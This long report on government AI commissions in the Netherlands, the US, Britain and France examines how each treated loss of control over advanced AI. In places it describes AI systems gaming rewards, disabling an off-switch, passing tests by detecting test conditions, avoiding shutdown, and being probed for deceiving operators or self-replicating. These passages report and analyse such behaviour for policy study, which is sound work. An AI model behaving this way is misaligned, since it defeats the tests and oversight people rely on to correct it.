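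In the Netherlands, the government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022 and gave the data protection authority a coordinating role in supervising algorithms in 2023. Both measures matched the council's thinking, though a scandal over childcare benefits had already made them politically urgent. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

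| Report | Superintelligence or strong AI | Loss of control on the five-step scale | Oversight of decisions on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villani, 2018 | "Purely speculative" | Mentioned | Recommended: audits and discrimination assessments |
| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Has no place in the five levels | No step | Recommended; the EU made similar levels binding in 2024 |
| Enquete Commission, 2020 | "Very unlikely" in the short or medium term | Mentioned | Recommended: regular checks for discrimination |
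| WRR, 2021 | A matter for demystification | Mentioned | Recommended; the government took on the algorithm register |

The Enquete Commission's forecast does not qualify as "assessed" because it was a single sentence about human-level AI and did not examine how people could lose control.

### Did distant scenarios distract from present harms?

Villani and the Dutch council implied that talk of superintelligence distracted from existing harms. In 2018 no AI system in use could have escaped its operators. The existing harms were well documented, as the COMPAS and childcare benefit cases show, and they justified putting discrimination first.

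The claim that attention was going to the wrong place is weaker. Villani himself observed that, speculation aside, debates tended to "crystallize" around everyday algorithms, which suggests that they had not been diverted. A modest research programme on controllability would also have cost little. As a model for France, he described a US military programme on explainable AI in which one university received €5.2 million to fund eight researchers for three years. The same sum would have been about 0.35% of the €1.5 billion that France planned to spend.

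Researchers could also study part of the problem by experiment, so "purely speculative" was already too strong in March 2018. In 2016 OpenAI had described a program that learned a boat-racing game and, instead of finishing the race, circled endlessly to collect points. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published a set of simple test worlds, including one in which a learning program could reach its goal more reliably by disabling its own off-switch. These toy examples gave little evidence about when, or whether, the problem would matter outside a laboratory.

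Expert opinion did not support a flat dismissal either. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Such forecasts are unreliable, and many respondents agreed with the Enquete Commission that human-level AI was not close.

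*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), a German-language discussion paper for a foundation that promotes effective altruism, had already made the same case as the EU draft for taking low-probability risks seriously. Metzinger was a co-author. Academic journals were discussing the subject too, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

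The Enquete Commission was willing to support distant and uncertain projects when it saw a benefit in them. It wanted the state to fund "AI Moonshot Projects", and it asked research funders to identify medium- and long-term topics, from energy supply to e-democracy. The summary's list of topics does not include keeping control of more capable systems. The members had judged strong AI unlikely for the time being, and they treated this as a reason to leave it out of both the research agenda and the law.

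The subject returned to the Bundestag in July 2025, when the government answered a parliamentary question about AI systems that had acted in tests to avoid being shut down (Bundestag, 2025). Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, warned in *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* (2026) that AGI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and that Germany was inadequately prepared. One of Bitkom's executives, Susanne Dehmel, had sat on the Enquete Commission as an expert. Bitkom's range begins only ten years after the commission reported, which is little time to build a research field from nothing.

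## The US National Security Commission, 2018–2021: control as tested reliability

The US Congress gave its main AI inquiry to a defence-focused body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created in August 2018. Its members asked how soldiers and officials could trust AI enough to use it, whereas the French, German and Dutch reports were mostly about officials and judges who might defer to a machine. The NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, called for much more testing of AI systems and for a public promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

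### A mandate to advance AI

According to NSCAI's *Preface*, Congress wanted recommendations that would "advance the development" of AI and related technologies for national security. Most of the subjects the law told the commission to examine concerned competitiveness, investment, workforce and data. The law also listed ethics and the risks of military use, including "escalation dynamics", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. Another clause covered the future evolution of AI and ways of managing it. The commission could therefore consider loss of control, but as part of an inquiry meant to advance AI development.

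NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* describes the commission's mission as maintaining the United States' advantage in AI. Half of the 16 chapters in the commission's report come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition". At the report's launch, the chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

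Leaders of six congressional committees, from both parties, chose 12 of the 15 members. The defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. Schmidt had run Google, and the vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy defence secretary. Four members came from large technology companies: Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Steve Chien, Ken Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark and Jason Matheny worked at universities and research institutes. Chris Darby and Gilman Louie were technology investors. Mignon Clyburn and Katharina McFarland had held senior government posts.

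At least two of the commissioners knew the debate about long-term risk well. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. Horvitz had convened a panel of AI researchers in 2008 that discussed, among other things, a large-scale loss of control. Most of the panel doubted this would happen but wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. NSCAI reached much the same position, so its omissions were not due to ignorance of the debate.

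### Chapter 7: how much confidence is enough?

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's main chapter on safety, starts from the concern that leaders will not adopt AI systems, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them if they routinely fail or behave unpredictably. The phrase "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. The commission made recommendations in five areas.

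| Issue area | Main recommendations | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Robust and reliable AI | Fund research on security, robustness and interpretability; assess risks; design systems that limit the damage when a part fails | Federal research funders and agencies |
| Human-AI teaming | Study how people and AI work together; clarify human roles; train staff | National security research laboratories and agencies |
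| Testing | Build new testing methods and ranges; publish standards, metrics and tools | The Department of Defense; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Leadership | Appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI; create a standing group of experts | Each national security department and branch of the armed services; the National AI Initiative Office |
| Accountability | Extend accountability rules to a system's whole life; protect people who raise concerns; audit systems and hear appeals | National security departments and agencies |

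The commission called testing "a priority task". It used the term TEVV, short for testing and evaluation, verification and validation. Testing and evaluation mean running a system and judging the results. Verification means checking that the system matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. Suppose an army orders software to find trucks in drone footage, and the contract requires it to find 95% of the trucks in an agreed set of images. Engineers can verify the software by showing that it meets this requirement. It may still fail validation if those images contained no dust or camouflage, or if it raises so many false alarms that the crew start ignoring it.

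Machine learning makes both checks harder. Engineers do not write out the system's behaviour line by line, retraining can change it, and the system's limits may be unknown in advance. The commission therefore wanted testing to continue after deployment and systems to be built so that agencies could monitor them as they ran.

This is control in the second sense set out at the start, in which a system performs in use as it did in tests. In its summary of the chapter, the commission described failure as false alarms and missed detections, brittleness in unfamiliar conditions, vulnerability to attack, and bias. A misaligned system may have none of these faults. For example, maintenance software rewarded for reducing the number of reported breakdowns might learn to discourage the reports, and it could do so while being robust, secure and consistent and scoring very well.

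Some of the remedies would still help. Interpretability research might reveal what the maintenance software had learned, and a design that limits the effects of a failed component could also limit the effects of a misaligned one. But passing a test is good evidence only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions.

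The testing proposals had some effect. The defence act that became law in January 2021 adopted several of the commission's earlier recommendations and also required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published two years later. Tested reliability therefore rates as "assigned to a named actor" on the five-step scale, although the framework was voluntary for companies and agencies.

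### AGI as a goal

The commission discussed AGI mainly as something to build. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) explains that AI still could not carry skills from one task to another as people do. Researchers disagreed on whether this ability would come from particular breakthroughs or whether progress would come one skill at a time. The commissioners wrote that more general AI would have an enormous impact on the economy, society and security, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They concluded that the United States should still study such systems and work to achieve them.

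The NSCAI passage calls for work towards AGI without attaching a warning, whereas the EU expert group's first draft had called for research into how AGI might go wrong. The scale therefore has no step for loss of control through AGI.

The final version of NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* keeps the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" and the remark about how far AI differed from human abilities. In the same chapter, the commissioners noted that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's, which is a good reason to distrust long forecasts.

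In an appendix of recommended practices, the commission wrote about aligning AI systems with American values and the rule of law. That concerns whether agencies use AI lawfully and with respect for privacy and fairness. In this reference report, alignment means the separate technical problem of getting a system to pursue the aims it is given, which an agency may fail to solve even when its aims are lawful.

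### Chapter 4: weapons and escalation

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concludes that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorises their use. It says that the Pentagon's procedures are good enough to ensure this and that there is little evidence that Russia or China has equivalent ones.

The commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had not agreed on how to define such weapons. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons. Russia and China would probably break their promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that obey international law.

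The commission opposed requiring a person to approve every step of an attack. It argued that once a commander has authorised a strike on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete later steps alone while the commander remains accountable. How often a human should step in depends on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a changing city may need frequent authorisation, while one operating underwater may need less. The commission feared that requiring approval at every step would push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons. Its interim report had taken a similar line and never used the Pentagon's favoured phrase, "human in the loop" (Breaking Defense, 2019).

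The chapter comes closest to loss of control in its discussion of escalation. AI may speed up fighting until commanders have no time to calm a crisis, and opposing systems may interact in ways that neither side has tested. Even reliable weapons pose this danger, because two weapons can each work as designed and still drive each other towards a larger war. Testing at home offers limited protection, since no country can test its weapons against a rival's secret ones. The commission proposed talks with Russia and China, which might lead to rules modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, made by the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent naval clashes. The three countries might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems to block escalation unless a human intervenes.

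The words "loss of control" appear in a different passage of the chapter, on proliferation, where they mainly mean that unauthorised people have obtained a weapon. The commission wanted research into features that would stop such people from using or reprogramming it, and suggested that the United States might share these features with Russia and China. Its model was the electronic lock on nuclear weapons, which it said the United States had shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission was unsure whether anyone could build such a safeguard for AI without also improving a rival's weapons.

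### Only humans authorise nuclear weapons

The chapter's first recommendation was that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission wanted this affirmation included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy. It also wanted similar commitments from Russia and China. These commitments could not be verified, but they could reduce each country's fear that its rivals were automating their arsenals, and so reduce its incentive to automate its own.

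The commission still wanted AI to help with early warning and with combining sensor data. That exception leaves a weakness, because a president who must decide within minutes based on an AI system's warning is much like Villani's judge, who is formally free to disagree but has little basis for doing so.

Governments took up the recommendation fairly quickly. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in October that year the Pentagon put a similar commitment in the Nuclear Posture Review. This commitment was broader than the commission's wording because it covered actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. In October 2024 the White House barred national security agencies from using AI to remove humans from those actions. A month later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping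 agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in December Congress wrote a statement of policy on the subject into law. Russia had made no equivalent pledge by the end of 2024.

The proposal thus went from "recommended" to "made binding", at least within the US government, in under four years. It was unusually easy to accept because American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation, so the United States gave up nothing it had planned to do. That also makes the commission's influence hard to measure, though the commitment did appear in the document the commission had named.

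### What outside experts had asked for

Five months before the final report, three organisations that work on catastrophic risk had urged the commission to go further. In *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" among the possible causes of failure in power grids and nuclear command systems.

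Several of their requests match the final report. They wanted human oversight of any AI system that controls highly destructive weapons, "nuclear in particular", and the commission made a more specific recommendation on authorisation. They asked for talks with rivals as well as allies, which the commission also proposed. They also supported a standing group of experts, which was the commission's own earlier idea. No available evidence shows that their submission changed the report.

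The commission's position on testing only partly matches that of the three organisations. They wanted tests to account for "tail risks", very unlikely failures that could cause mass casualties or a major war, and an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office, to review the testing periodically. The commission agreed that existing methods were inadequate and called for aggressive stress testing, but its summary of chapter 7 sets no separate requirement for catastrophic failures. An average score could hide such a failure, since a system that works 99.9% of the time may look excellent even if the remaining 0.1% includes a mistaken attack.

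The commission did not follow their advice on autonomous weapons or AGI. They had asked for a presidential order on autonomous weapons that would include a study of possible international limits, including a ban, but the commission considered existing procedures sufficient. They had also wanted intelligence forecasts to pay particular attention to AGI because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The draft report kept the reference to uncertainty but presented AGI as an opportunity.

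### Binding limits and the race with China

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had a different complaint, that the commission had not proposed any substantive limits for Congress to enact. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) credits the commission with proposing mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to recommend legal restrictions, but argues that it could not "simply kick the can down the road". EPIC had already won a lawsuit that forced the commission to open its meetings and release thousands of pages of records.

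In its report, the commission looked to the task force for legal limits and argued against a weapons treaty mainly because of the problem of verifying compliance. That argument is reasonable for a treaty with Russia but weak against domestic limits, which American auditors and courts could check. The commission also accepted an unverifiable promise on nuclear weapons because it thought the promise would be useful.

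Other critics objected to the race itself. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said the focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The three organisations had made a related point in their submission, citing *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper models several teams competing to build a powerful AI system first, where each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams, or more hostility between them, can raise the risk of disaster.

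In their draft, the commissioners acknowledged the danger of haste. They borrowed a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry", and warned that a rushed system could make the public lose confidence in AI. They also argued that delay would leave a later generation with outdated tools against a modern adversary. This is a fair reply if the danger is unreliability, since a weapon that malfunctions harms the side that built it, and even a country in a race has reason to test. It is much weaker if the danger is misalignment, because a misaligned system might pass its tests and outperform its rivals, and the country that deployed it first would gain an advantage. MeriTalk reported that by 2024 another congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like" race to AGI.

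## Britain, 2018–2024: from one sentence in a strategy to a testing institute

Britain also turned to testing. America's NSCAI had wanted evidence that an AI system would do its job, whereas by the end of 2023 the British government was paying researchers to find out whether a system could deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. This concern had entered British policy two years earlier, as a sentence in a national strategy. The strategy's expert advisers had not asked for that sentence in their own report.

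### The Lords committee and the AI Council

In June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider AI's economic, ethical and social implications. Its 13 members, all legislators, received 223 written submissions, including one from a researcher at CSER, the Cambridge centre that later commented on the EU guidelines. In *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee considered only narrow AI because it saw "little to no progress" towards AGI. The only source it cited for this judgement was written evidence from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge.

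The committee mentioned superintelligent machines in its summary but thought the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It came closest to a rule on control in one of its five proposed ethical principles, that AI should never have the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people" (quoted in Rutland, *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'*). This principle limits the power that people choose to give a machine but doesn't cover power it might gain without their permission.

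On the five-step scale, loss of control was therefore only "mentioned". The committee considered AI-specific legislation inappropriate for the time being and preferred to rely on existing regulators. One recommendation, however, came partly from a concern about safety. Researchers at another Cambridge centre had warned the members that countries might neglect safety and ethics in an AI arms race. The committee asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for ethical AI, but no such summit took place by then.

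The AI Council, which the government set up in 2019, is closer to an expert commission because its members were outside experts from business, universities and the public sector. Its *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, makes 16 recommendations on research, skills, data and the adoption of AI. None of them concerns AGI or existential risk. The nearest is a suggested "moonshot", an ambitious research programme, to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". The council wanted these methods because they would speed up the use of AI in many sectors.

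Contributors to the roadmap included Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had both spoken publicly about long-term risks. But the council set out to explain how Britain could gain more from AI, and it mainly asked for a national strategy.

### The sentence of September 2021

The government granted that request eight months later. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) went further than its advisers had, stating that the government takes seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which would change Britain and other countries in ways nobody could predict.

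An earlier passage in the strategy explained the reasoning. Like the Lords committee, the strategy noted AI's long history of failed promises, in which breakthroughs had stayed "about 20 years away". It still called it critical to watch how the technology developed, because concern about systems that were not aligned with humans was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Its first focus was on existing systems.

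The government attached these commitments to the sentence, some in the same section and some in a summary of key actions:

| Commitment | Who would act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to raise awareness of AI safety | Government, no unit named | Six months |
| Coordinate assessments of long-term AI safety and risks, including reviews of officials' technical expertise and of the value of research infrastructure | Office for AI | None |
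| Learn how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | Government, with defence and security bodies and leading researchers | A year or more |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly | Government, no unit named | None |
| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government and the national security agencies | None |
| Support safety through research on AI theory | National AI Research and Innovation Programme | A year or more |
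| Review the approach to emerging technologies | National Resilience Strategy | None |
| Publish how the armed forces will adopt and use AI | Ministry of Defence | Three months |
| Use investment-screening powers against a few worrying actors | Government | None |

The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two ministries, had a defined task, so the concern had reached "assigned to a named actor" without a recommendation from the AI Council. The commitments were modest. Most were to watch, review or learn, and investment screening deals with hostile buyers rather than misaligned AI. The government specified no funding for any of them, although it counted more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014.

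In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation, a statement of policy for consultation. It proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply, at first without a legal duty to do so. None of its six groups of illustrative risks involves loss of control. The example under "safety" is a chatbot that passes on dangerous advice it found online. A planned central team would monitor risks across the economy, including unlikely but severe ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", a line that CSER welcomed. Long-term risk thus kept its place on the scale, but it went from having a section with its own actions to being one example of what a monitoring team might consider.

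### From April to November 2023

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce began largely as industrial policy, since the money was meant to help Britain build its own capability in these models and encourage their safe use throughout the economy.

The taskforce's purpose changed after Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* two months earlier calling for companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". He reported to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary. In its first progress report, in September, the taskforce described itself as a research team inside government that would evaluate risks at the frontier of AI, and it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. Its advisory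 board included Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Unlike an expert commission, the taskforce could hire staff and run experiments itself.

The progress report also indicates that little had come of the 2021 commitments. When Hogarth arrived, the technology department had one full-time frontier AI researcher.

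In August, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report that listed twelve challenges for AI governance, starting with bias and privacy. On the twelfth, the "existential" challenge, the committee noted that some people regarded AI as a major threat to human life, and reasoned that if this was possible, governance had to protect national security. It wanted the government to address all twelve challenges and to announce an AI bill that November, but the government did not announce one. The report put the concern at "recommended", though in general terms, since the committee proposed no specific safeguard against loss of control.

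In October the government published its own assessment, a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, in which officials described two routes to loss of control. People might hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until they could not easily take them back. Or AI systems might actively reduce human control, which would require both a tendency to act that way and the ability to succeed. The officials reported that many experts thought such an outcome very unlikely, while others considered it a real possibility. The paper counts as "assessed" because it explained a mechanism and weighed opinion, as the EU group's footnote 20 had begun to do in 2018. The UK government later called itself the first to publish a formal assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks.

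On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that substantial risks might arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Control here has the fourth meaning, the ability to stop a capable autonomous system. As with other consensus texts, though, governments could endorse the wording for different reasons, whether they feared a machine takeover or only wanted chatbots to follow instructions. The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own countries, but made no binding commitments. They also supported a scientific review led by Bengio, which became the *International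 AI Safety Report*.

### What the AI Safety Institute could do

At the summit the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government described the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind. The institute inherited the £100 million. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. It also promised the institute priority access to public supercomputers.

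The institute's functions were to test advanced AI systems, do safety research, and share information with other governments, companies and the public. It planned tests in four areas: the use of models for harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons; the models' effect on society; how well their safeguards worked; and loss of control. To test for loss of control, it wanted to look for abilities that might come before it, such as deceiving operators, self-replicating and adapting to people's attempts to intervene.

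The institute was not a regulator and could not compel a company to hand over a model, delay a release or impose a fine. At Bletchley, several leading companies had agreed that governments should be able to test models before and after release, but the agreement was voluntary. In its final report, in May 2024, the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access before release, and asked the government to name any that refused.

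The institute published its first substantial results the same month. It had tested five unnamed models from major companies, partly with more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology. Several models answered these at about the level of someone with a doctorate. Simple tricks could bypass the safeguards of all five. To study autonomy, the testers gave the models tools and set them tasks such as programming. Two models completed short, simple tasks, but none could plan and carry out long sequences of actions.

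That last result was reassuring for 2024 because a model that cannot manage a long task is unlikely to escape its operators, whatever its goals. But the result concerned the models' abilities, so it does not establish that people could control a more capable successor. It gives researchers a baseline for later models, something the reviews promised in 2021 could not have provided.

The national strategy and the institute both rank as "assigned to a named actor", so the scale does not reflect most of what changed. In 2021 the Office for AI had a coordinating task with no dedicated budget. Two years later, an organisation with £100 million was recruiting specialists to measure the same risk.

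### Far-off risks and present harms

Just before the summit, more than 100 civil society groups, trade unions and individuals told Sunak in a letter that the event was a missed opportunity. They objected that it left out the workers and communities AI already affected, and that large technology companies had a real voice but small firms and creative workers did not. The US vice president, Kamala Harris, made a related point in London during the summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

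The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) criticised the government's priorities more broadly. The committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It thought the government had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety", according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law. Computing's *House of Lords report on AI urges more positive vision for LLMs* gives copyright infringement and misinformation as examples of the immediate problems the committee wanted ministers to address. The chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", according to the technology news site DIGIT. The committee also feared regulatory capture, in which large companies shape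 the rules to suit themselves.

Wooldridge was the committee's specialist adviser, as Stowell recalled in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) debate that November. His evidence had also supported the earlier Lords committee's judgement on AGI, so the two committees' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two wholly independent reviews would be.

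Sunak had already answered part of the criticism in a speech a week before the summit. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over losing control of AI and that experts disagreed about whether it could happen, but that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing. The Lords committee's forecast does not refute this argument, because preparing for a danger that is unlikely within ten years may still take that long. The government could also point out that the institute studied misuse and effects on society. Much of its early testing concerned chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, all of which the committee considered important.

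The critics were right about the balance of resources. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to improve their AI skills, a tenth of what it had given the taskforce. Yet those regulators were responsible for dealing with most of the harms that the letter and Harris had described. The fear of regulatory capture is less convincing as an objection to the institute, which had no power to license models and so could not keep small competitors out of the market.

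The Lords committee distinguished existential risk from catastrophic risk, which it also thought unlikely within three years but could not rule out. Although it was sceptical about extinction, it called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, whereas the government preferred voluntary testing at that stage.

### What changed between 2021 and 2023

AI models had improved a great deal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and ministers could try both. But the white paper appeared two weeks after GPT-4 and mentioned AGI only in passing. That suggests the new models had not changed the government's thinking, although officials spend months drafting a white paper and may not have had time to revise it. Better models also cannot explain why Britain acted before France or Germany, whose governments had access to the same products.

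The people around the government changed quickly that spring. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, sent the technology department (DSIT) a response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, which noted "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" since March. In late May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Days later, all three signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The taskforce's budget is the best evidence that individuals mattered. Ministers had set aside the £100 million before Hogarth's appointment, mainly for capability and adoption, but the taskforce spent it on safety research under Hogarth, a chair who had publicly called for caution.

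Hogarth's team could also test models for dangerous capabilities, a method officials had lacked in 2021. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a group Christiano had founded tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. It found that the model could not do so effectively, and OpenAI published a description of the tests in March 2023. A government could fund more of these tests without passing a law, and companies could agree to them without giving up the right to release their products. People who doubted that AGI was possible could still support the tests, because they also measured whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

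Several governments probably became interested in 2023 because models had improved. Britain moved early and spent so much partly because it chose Hogarth and his colleagues. Because tests were available, the response was a laboratory rather than a licensing law. Their availability also explains some of the response's weakness, since companies accepted testing partly because it left release decisions to them.

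In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won the election in July, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim without naming a bill. By the end of 2024 the government had not introduced a bill, and the institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, still needed companies' consent to test their models.

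## Four reports of 2024 that disagreed about catastrophic risk

By early 2024, government advisers everywhere could read the same public evidence about advanced AI, including OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 tests, the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the Bletchley Declaration. Four reports completed that year still reached very different conclusions. On 11 March, an American contractor urged the US government to outlaw the largest AI training runs. Two days later, a French commission told the country's president that there was no need to fear AI. On 19 November, a US congressional commission proposed a crash programme to build AGI, and a week later a Swedish commission published a plan for catching up with other countries.

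### France's AI Commission: vigilance on a small budget

France set up its commission in September 2023, five years after the Villani report. According to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research data service CASD, its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who headed the board of the École normale supérieure. Its mandate, quoted in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". The 15 members met weekly for about six months, held hearings with some 600 experts and stakeholders, and consulted about 7,000 members of the public through an app. They described the result as a majority consensus.

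Three members worked for companies that build advanced models: Yann LeCun at Meta, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, and Arthur Mensch at Mistral, the French company he had co-founded. Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. LeCun had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over the world. The commission also included a trade unionist, a law professor and several academic computer scientists, but nobody known for research on loss of control.

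In a chapter on the question "Should we be afraid of AI?", the commission answered no, but said people should stay vigilant, as with any tool. It recalled that people had once feared that fast trains would blind their passengers. It sorted the risks of AI into imperfection, malicious use and systemic risk, and discussed existential risk under the last heading. The members wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence at every task, let alone threaten humanity. They called such prospects hypothetical and refused to make them the "alpha and omega" of France's approach. But they concluded that France needed to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks.

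That conclusion is much weaker by the end of the report. Recommendation 24 asks for public and private organisations that can evaluate AI systems, but its explanation mostly concerns reliability, bias and compliance with the EU's AI Act in fields such as medicine and recruitment. The commission priced it at €15 million over five years, out of a €27 billion plan. Semiconductors would get €7.7 billion, about 500 times as much. The commission also argued against giving one authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", sole responsibility for applying the Act, because regulators in each sector would then learn less about AI.

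The commission was more ambitious about international rules. It wanted a treaty to create a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them, and would also review the science. States and their organisations would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies and other groups would hold the rest. Such a body could in principle set standards for keeping advanced systems under control, but the commission did not propose this.

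Two parliamentary bodies heard both chairs on 26 March, according to the Sénat, the upper house. In January 2025 the government announced a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The institute linked existing public bodies instead of creating a new one, much as the commission had preferred. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office, dates a third phase of the national AI strategy to the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

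### Was the French text "unscientific"?

Critics answered the commission with a "counter-expertise". An English draft of its summary, *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report*, accuses the commission of an "unscientific approach" and lists seven failings. The draft leaves blank the numbers of supporting experts and organisations, so it doesn't show how many people agreed with it. Its claims about the French text are easy to check and vary a good deal in quality.

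The complaint about sources is correct. The commission wrote that 60 experts and celebrities had signed the extinction statement, but its footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement two months later, and hundreds of people signed it. The commission did not address the signatories' reasons. Its story about trains shows that some fears of new technology were baseless, but not whether the fear of extinction from AI is.

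Two of the other charges are overstated. The critics allege that the commission failed to anticipate future AI, but it devoted a chapter to whether to prepare for machines smarter than people and concluded that the answer was yes. Its members expected AI to support people in every task by the end of the decade and to gradually overtake them in more areas. The critics also allege a "complete omission" of AI safety as a scientific field, but the commission discussed red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and called it very promising. However, in its chapters on fear, smarter machines and evaluation, the commission did not discuss whether a system might deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

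The draft is also imprecise about what experts believed. It refers in one place to "a significant portion" of AI experts, in another to a majority of AI safety experts, and in its list of failings to "the majority of AI experts". AI safety experts are a narrower group, and they often chose the field because they were worried. A better guide was available in January 2024, when Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The commission had passed over a concern that a very large share of the field took seriously, though probably not a clear majority.

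The critics blamed the commission's membership, particularly the influence of industry. Members did have conflicts of interest, especially on regulation and on open models, which Mistral released and the commission favoured. These conflicts explain less about the commission's position on existential risk, because industry was itself divided. The head of Google DeepMind, where Barral worked, had signed the extinction statement.

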